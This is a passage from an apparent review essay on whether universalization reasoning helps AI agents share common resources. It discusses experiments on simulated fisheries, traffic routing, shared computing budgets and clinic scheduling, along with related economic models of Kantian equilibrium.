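For example, suppose that σ is 0.5 and all boats selfishly fish for 4 days and catch 16 tons each. A rare boat that fishes for 3 days catches 15 tons against a selfish boat and 18 against its own kind, an average of 16.5, so its kind can spread. A population of full Kantians, which fish for 3 days and catch 18 tons each, isn't stable either, because a rare boat that fishes for 3.5 days averages 18.4. The type that resists invasion has a κ of 0.5.

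### Copies of the same agent

AI agents that only meet copies of themselves are an extreme case of agents meeting others similar to themselves. In *Kant-Q*, Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) designed a learning method for this situation and tested it on a simplified version of GovSim's fishery. Each agent learns by trial and error how valuable each possible catch is at each stock level, and keeps these values in a table rather than using a language model.

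An ordinary learner of this kind updates its table every month and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. A Kant-Q agent updates its table only after months in which everyone asked for the same catch, so it learns how each catch size works out when all five agents ask for it.

| Method | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, agents try the same catches together | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
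| Kant-Q, agents try catches independently | 5.4 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary learning from own catch | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary learning from the group's average catch | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |

The last row shows the best setting that Bharadwaj and colleagues report for learning from the group's average. Those agents learned roughly how much the group should take but divided it unequally. Kant-Q avoided the unequal division and also reached the best possible result with 200 agents.

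However, its success depended on an agreement in advance. The agents shared a sequence of random catches to try, so whenever they experimented, they all tried the same catch. If five agents picked independently and at random from the eight possible catches, they would all pick the same one only about once in 4,096 months.

The method fails when one agent is a free rider. If that agent always asks for 50 tons, the others never see a month in which everyone asks for 10, so they can't learn what 10 is worth. For every catch except 50, they keep the random values they started with. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having each agent test whether the others are Kantian and switch to the best selfish response if they aren't. That would protect an agent from exploitation, but agents that mistook each other for free riders could overfish a lake they would otherwise have shared.

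### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested how language-model agents handle a free rider. Four GPT-4o agents, told that they care about their village, shared the fish in the lake for three months. A fifth then joined, told to make money, take risks and break rules, and not to care whether the lake has fish in the future.

| Scenario | Runs lasting 12 months, without → with newcomer | Average months survived |
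|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% → 100% | 12 → 12 |
| Pasture | 20% → 0% | 6.6 → 4.4 |
| Pollution | 40% → 0% | 9.2 → 3.4 |
| All three | 53.3% → 33.3% | 9.3 → 6.6 |

The reported drop from 53.3% to 33.3% comes entirely from the pasture and the river. The fishery survived in every run. In one example, the newcomer caught a lot of fish in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it.

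In the fishery, GPT-4o's average catch was higher with the newcomer (81 tons) than without one (71 tons). Piatti and colleagues also report that the newcomer lowered the catch from 109 tons to 81, but 109 was GPT-4-turbo's result without a newcomer. The increase is plausible, since a greedy agent could, without harming the stock, take some of the fish that GPT-4o's cautious agents had been leaving.

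The comparison doesn't fully isolate the newcomer's effect, because the villagers' instructions also changed and the group started with four agents instead of five. Four agents can safely take 12.5 tons each, so they would have to cut back to 10 even if the newcomer were considerate. The researchers didn't try the universalization prompt in this experiment. It might have helped the villagers persuade the newcomer, or kept them taking their equal shares while the newcomer emptied the lake.

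### Agents that overfish by mistake

In the mixed groups in Curvo and colleagues' replication, GPT-4o-mini agents overfished at first but responded to what the DeepSeek-V3 agents said. This was enough to save the lake in a group of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, but not in a group of two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents.

Part of the reason is that the first catch does so much damage. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons and each DeepSeek-V3 agent takes 10, the lake grows back to 80 tons with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, 60 with two and 40 with three. But the groups with three lost the lake in the first month, so some agents must have taken more than that.

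The successful groups caught less than groups made up only of DeepSeek-V3, averaging 96 tons per agent compared with 119. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents sometimes took less than usual to prevent a collapse, as the four agents that cut their catch to 7.5 tons did. This sacrifice can be temporary if the partner is responsive.

### When the limit keeps a lake poor

If a group keeps taking the full limit after overfishing or disease has reduced the stock, it never recovers. The table shows what the group loses in the earlier example of a lake with 60 tons of fish.

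| Plan from a stock of 60 | First month | Each later month | Total over 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the current limit | 30 | 30 | 330 |
| Take 10 once, then the limit | 10 | 50 | 510 |
| Stop fishing once, then take the limit | 0 | 50 | 500 |

Even a complete ban in the first month costs just 10 tons compared with the best plan.

At this stock, the universalization prompt correctly states that the lake will shrink if everyone takes more than 6 tons. But an agent that treats 6 as the right catch will help keep the stock low. Asking what would happen if everyone took 6 doesn't reveal this problem, because the stock would stay the same. The agent would find it only by also asking what would happen if everyone took 2, and looking more than one month ahead.

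With a stock of 20 tons, taking the limit each month yields 110 tons over 11 months. If the group instead stops fishing for two months, takes 30 tons in the third and then 50 a month, it catches 430 tons. Piatti and colleagues leave sudden shocks to future work, so their results don't show whether agents would accept such a pause, with or without the universalization prompt.

### When some need more than others

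A pause is possible only if everyone can get by without fish. Suppose the lake in Rehm's fishery holds 60 tons, and the five agents have no savings and each need 7 tons a month to stay in. If all five take an equal share of the limit, they get 6 tons each and all drop out. If all five take the 7 tons they need, the stock falls to 50 tons and then 30, which is less than the 35 they need in the third month.

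If one agent takes nothing, the other four can take 7 tons each and the lake recovers fully in four months. It could then support five agents again, but the fifth has already dropped out. In this case, the plans that treat everyone alike are the worst, and universalizing doesn't determine who should take nothing.

The rule can sometimes include less extreme differences in need. A fisher with a large family could ask for a bigger catch on the same grounds as Ewing's father of ten. This again raises the problem of which facts belong in the rule. Piatti and colleagues propose testing whether agents would let a member of their group exceed a limit to avoid serious harm, without enabling exploitation, but they haven't run that experiment.

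Inequality can also make people disagree about what "the same" means. In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) study two people with different incomes who pay for something they both use. They assume nobody cheats, so free riding doesn't cause the disagreement. Each person's utility is the logarithm of the total contributed plus the logarithm of the money that person keeps, so multiplying the two amounts ranks outcomes in the same order. The table applies their equations to incomes of 10 and 20.

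| Arrangement | Poorer person gives | Richer person gives | Poorer person's score | Richer person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best alone | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Both give the same share of income | 5 | 10 | 75 | 150 |
| Both keep the same amount | 2.5 | 12.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Both cooperative arrangements are efficient and treat people "the same" in some sense. But the poorer person is worse off agreeing to give the same share than having no agreement. Sloev and Lianos prove that in their model this happens whenever the richer person's income is more than 1.25 times the poorer person's. If the ratio is only slightly above 1.25, the richer person can pay the poorer one to join and still be better off.

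The same difficulty arises without any difference in income. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) points out that describing the same choices in different units can change the Kantian equilibrium without changing the Nash equilibrium. So a fishery that tells everyone to cut back by the same proportion must first decide what to measure, because cutting every boat's days at sea by a fifth isn't the same as making every boat leave a fifth more fish in the water.

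### When the group shouldn't all do the same

Suppose 50 drivers are choosing between two roads, and either road would jam if they all took it. Asking "what if everyone did that?" counts against both roads, even though the drivers would do well if they split up.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found a failure of this kind in groups of 50 GPT agents. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

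This isn't a test of universalization, because the warning was a forecast and not a moral question. But it shows what can happen when similar agents all imagine the same crowd and respond in the same way. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

Small differences between agents can help them make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. Some groups got no number in their prompts, some got one number for all nine agents, and some got a different number for each agent. Groups based on the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average without a number, 5.1 with a common number and 7.25 with different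 numbers. Gemini's averages were 5.0, 5.5 and 7.25. The numbers didn't help Claude Haiku, which made the same choice in every condition.

Agents seem to have used the numbers as a reason to choose differently. For Sol, the total share of requests for the main option was almost the same with common and different numbers, but with different numbers the requests were spread better across the groups.

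Universalizing can still work here if agents apply it to a policy instead of an action. For example, everyone can follow the rule "drivers with even numbers take the first road and the rest take the second," even though it sends people different ways. Kant-Q can't learn such rules, because its tables only cover cases in which everyone takes the same action. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the main open direction for their method is to move from actions to policies.

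### Agents that work for different people

An agent that represents one user may also not know how urgent the other users' requests are. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each user has a separate agent. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings, including researchers who share a computing budget and patients who need appointments at a full clinic. None of the agents received a universalization prompt.

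With the shared computing budget, a coordinator based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. Some agents took too much, but others did nothing. In teams based on Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16. An agent that asked what would happen if every researcher submitted every job might also hold back, because the jobs would exceed the budget. If all the agents held back, the budget would go unused.

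Equal shares don't solve the problem either, because some jobs matter more than others and some are worth little unless they are finished. Paliskara and colleagues got better results by adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own and telling it to rank the work by value. In groups with four or eight users, teams with a lead agent did even better than the coordinator.

At the clinic, fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody's routine appointment. Leaving other people's appointments alone is a good rule for most callers, but here it could make urgent patients miss their deadlines. When Claude Opus 5's agents missed a deadline, they had usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine visit. The teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when the agents were told not to put urgent patients off and reminded to use what other callers said and to book before ending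 the call. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions.

Sometimes an agent failed because it hadn't yet received a message, which no moral principle would have fixed. In a third setting, personal assistants placed group orders, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but by the time the order went through, the request had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that made agents read their messages before ordering. Claude Opus 5's agents honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

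### Knowing when to universalize

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and a coauthor, 2024) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit when they make moral judgments, and so think harder when the stakes are high. Levine, Franklin and colleagues recommend much the same for AI systems.

In 2024, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this idea with 200 people and three language models in *Resource-rational moral judgment*. In one story, a doctor has ten patients waiting, and the first in line isn't the sickest. The doctor can follow first come, first served or treat someone sicker first. The patients' symptoms are mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. The table shows average ratings from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

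| Rating | People, low → high stakes | GPT-4, low → high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first in line | 5.6 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 6.5 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 → 5.4 | 3.4 → 4.8 |

People were more willing to break the rule when the stakes were high. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction, but when the researchers asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first person in line. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B showed no significant effect of stakes in this story. All three models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

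In another story, a stranger offers a man money to paint his neighbors' front doors blue. People found it more acceptable to agree for $5 million (5.3) than for $50,000 (4.4). Someone who always considers what the neighbors would accept would also approve more of the larger offer, because it leaves more money to share with them. So the difference doesn't prove that people thought harder when more money was involved.

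Wu and colleagues compared rules with reasoning about consequences and agreements, so their experiment doesn't show when people choose to universalize. *How do People Universalize* is closer to that question. It compares people's judgments about queue-jumping with several simplified ways of imagining what would happen if everyone ignored the queue. According to the paper, imagining this fully is extremely complex because each person plans while anticipating what the others will do. People may therefore need shortcuts even after deciding to universalize.

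Effort probably isn't the whole explanation. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a reply to the theory, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use or should use. The drivers can easily ask what would happen if everyone took the same road, but the answer doesn't tell them how to split up. At the depleted lake, an agent can just as easily calculate the current limit, but if it stops there, it will never consider whether the group should fish less for a month.
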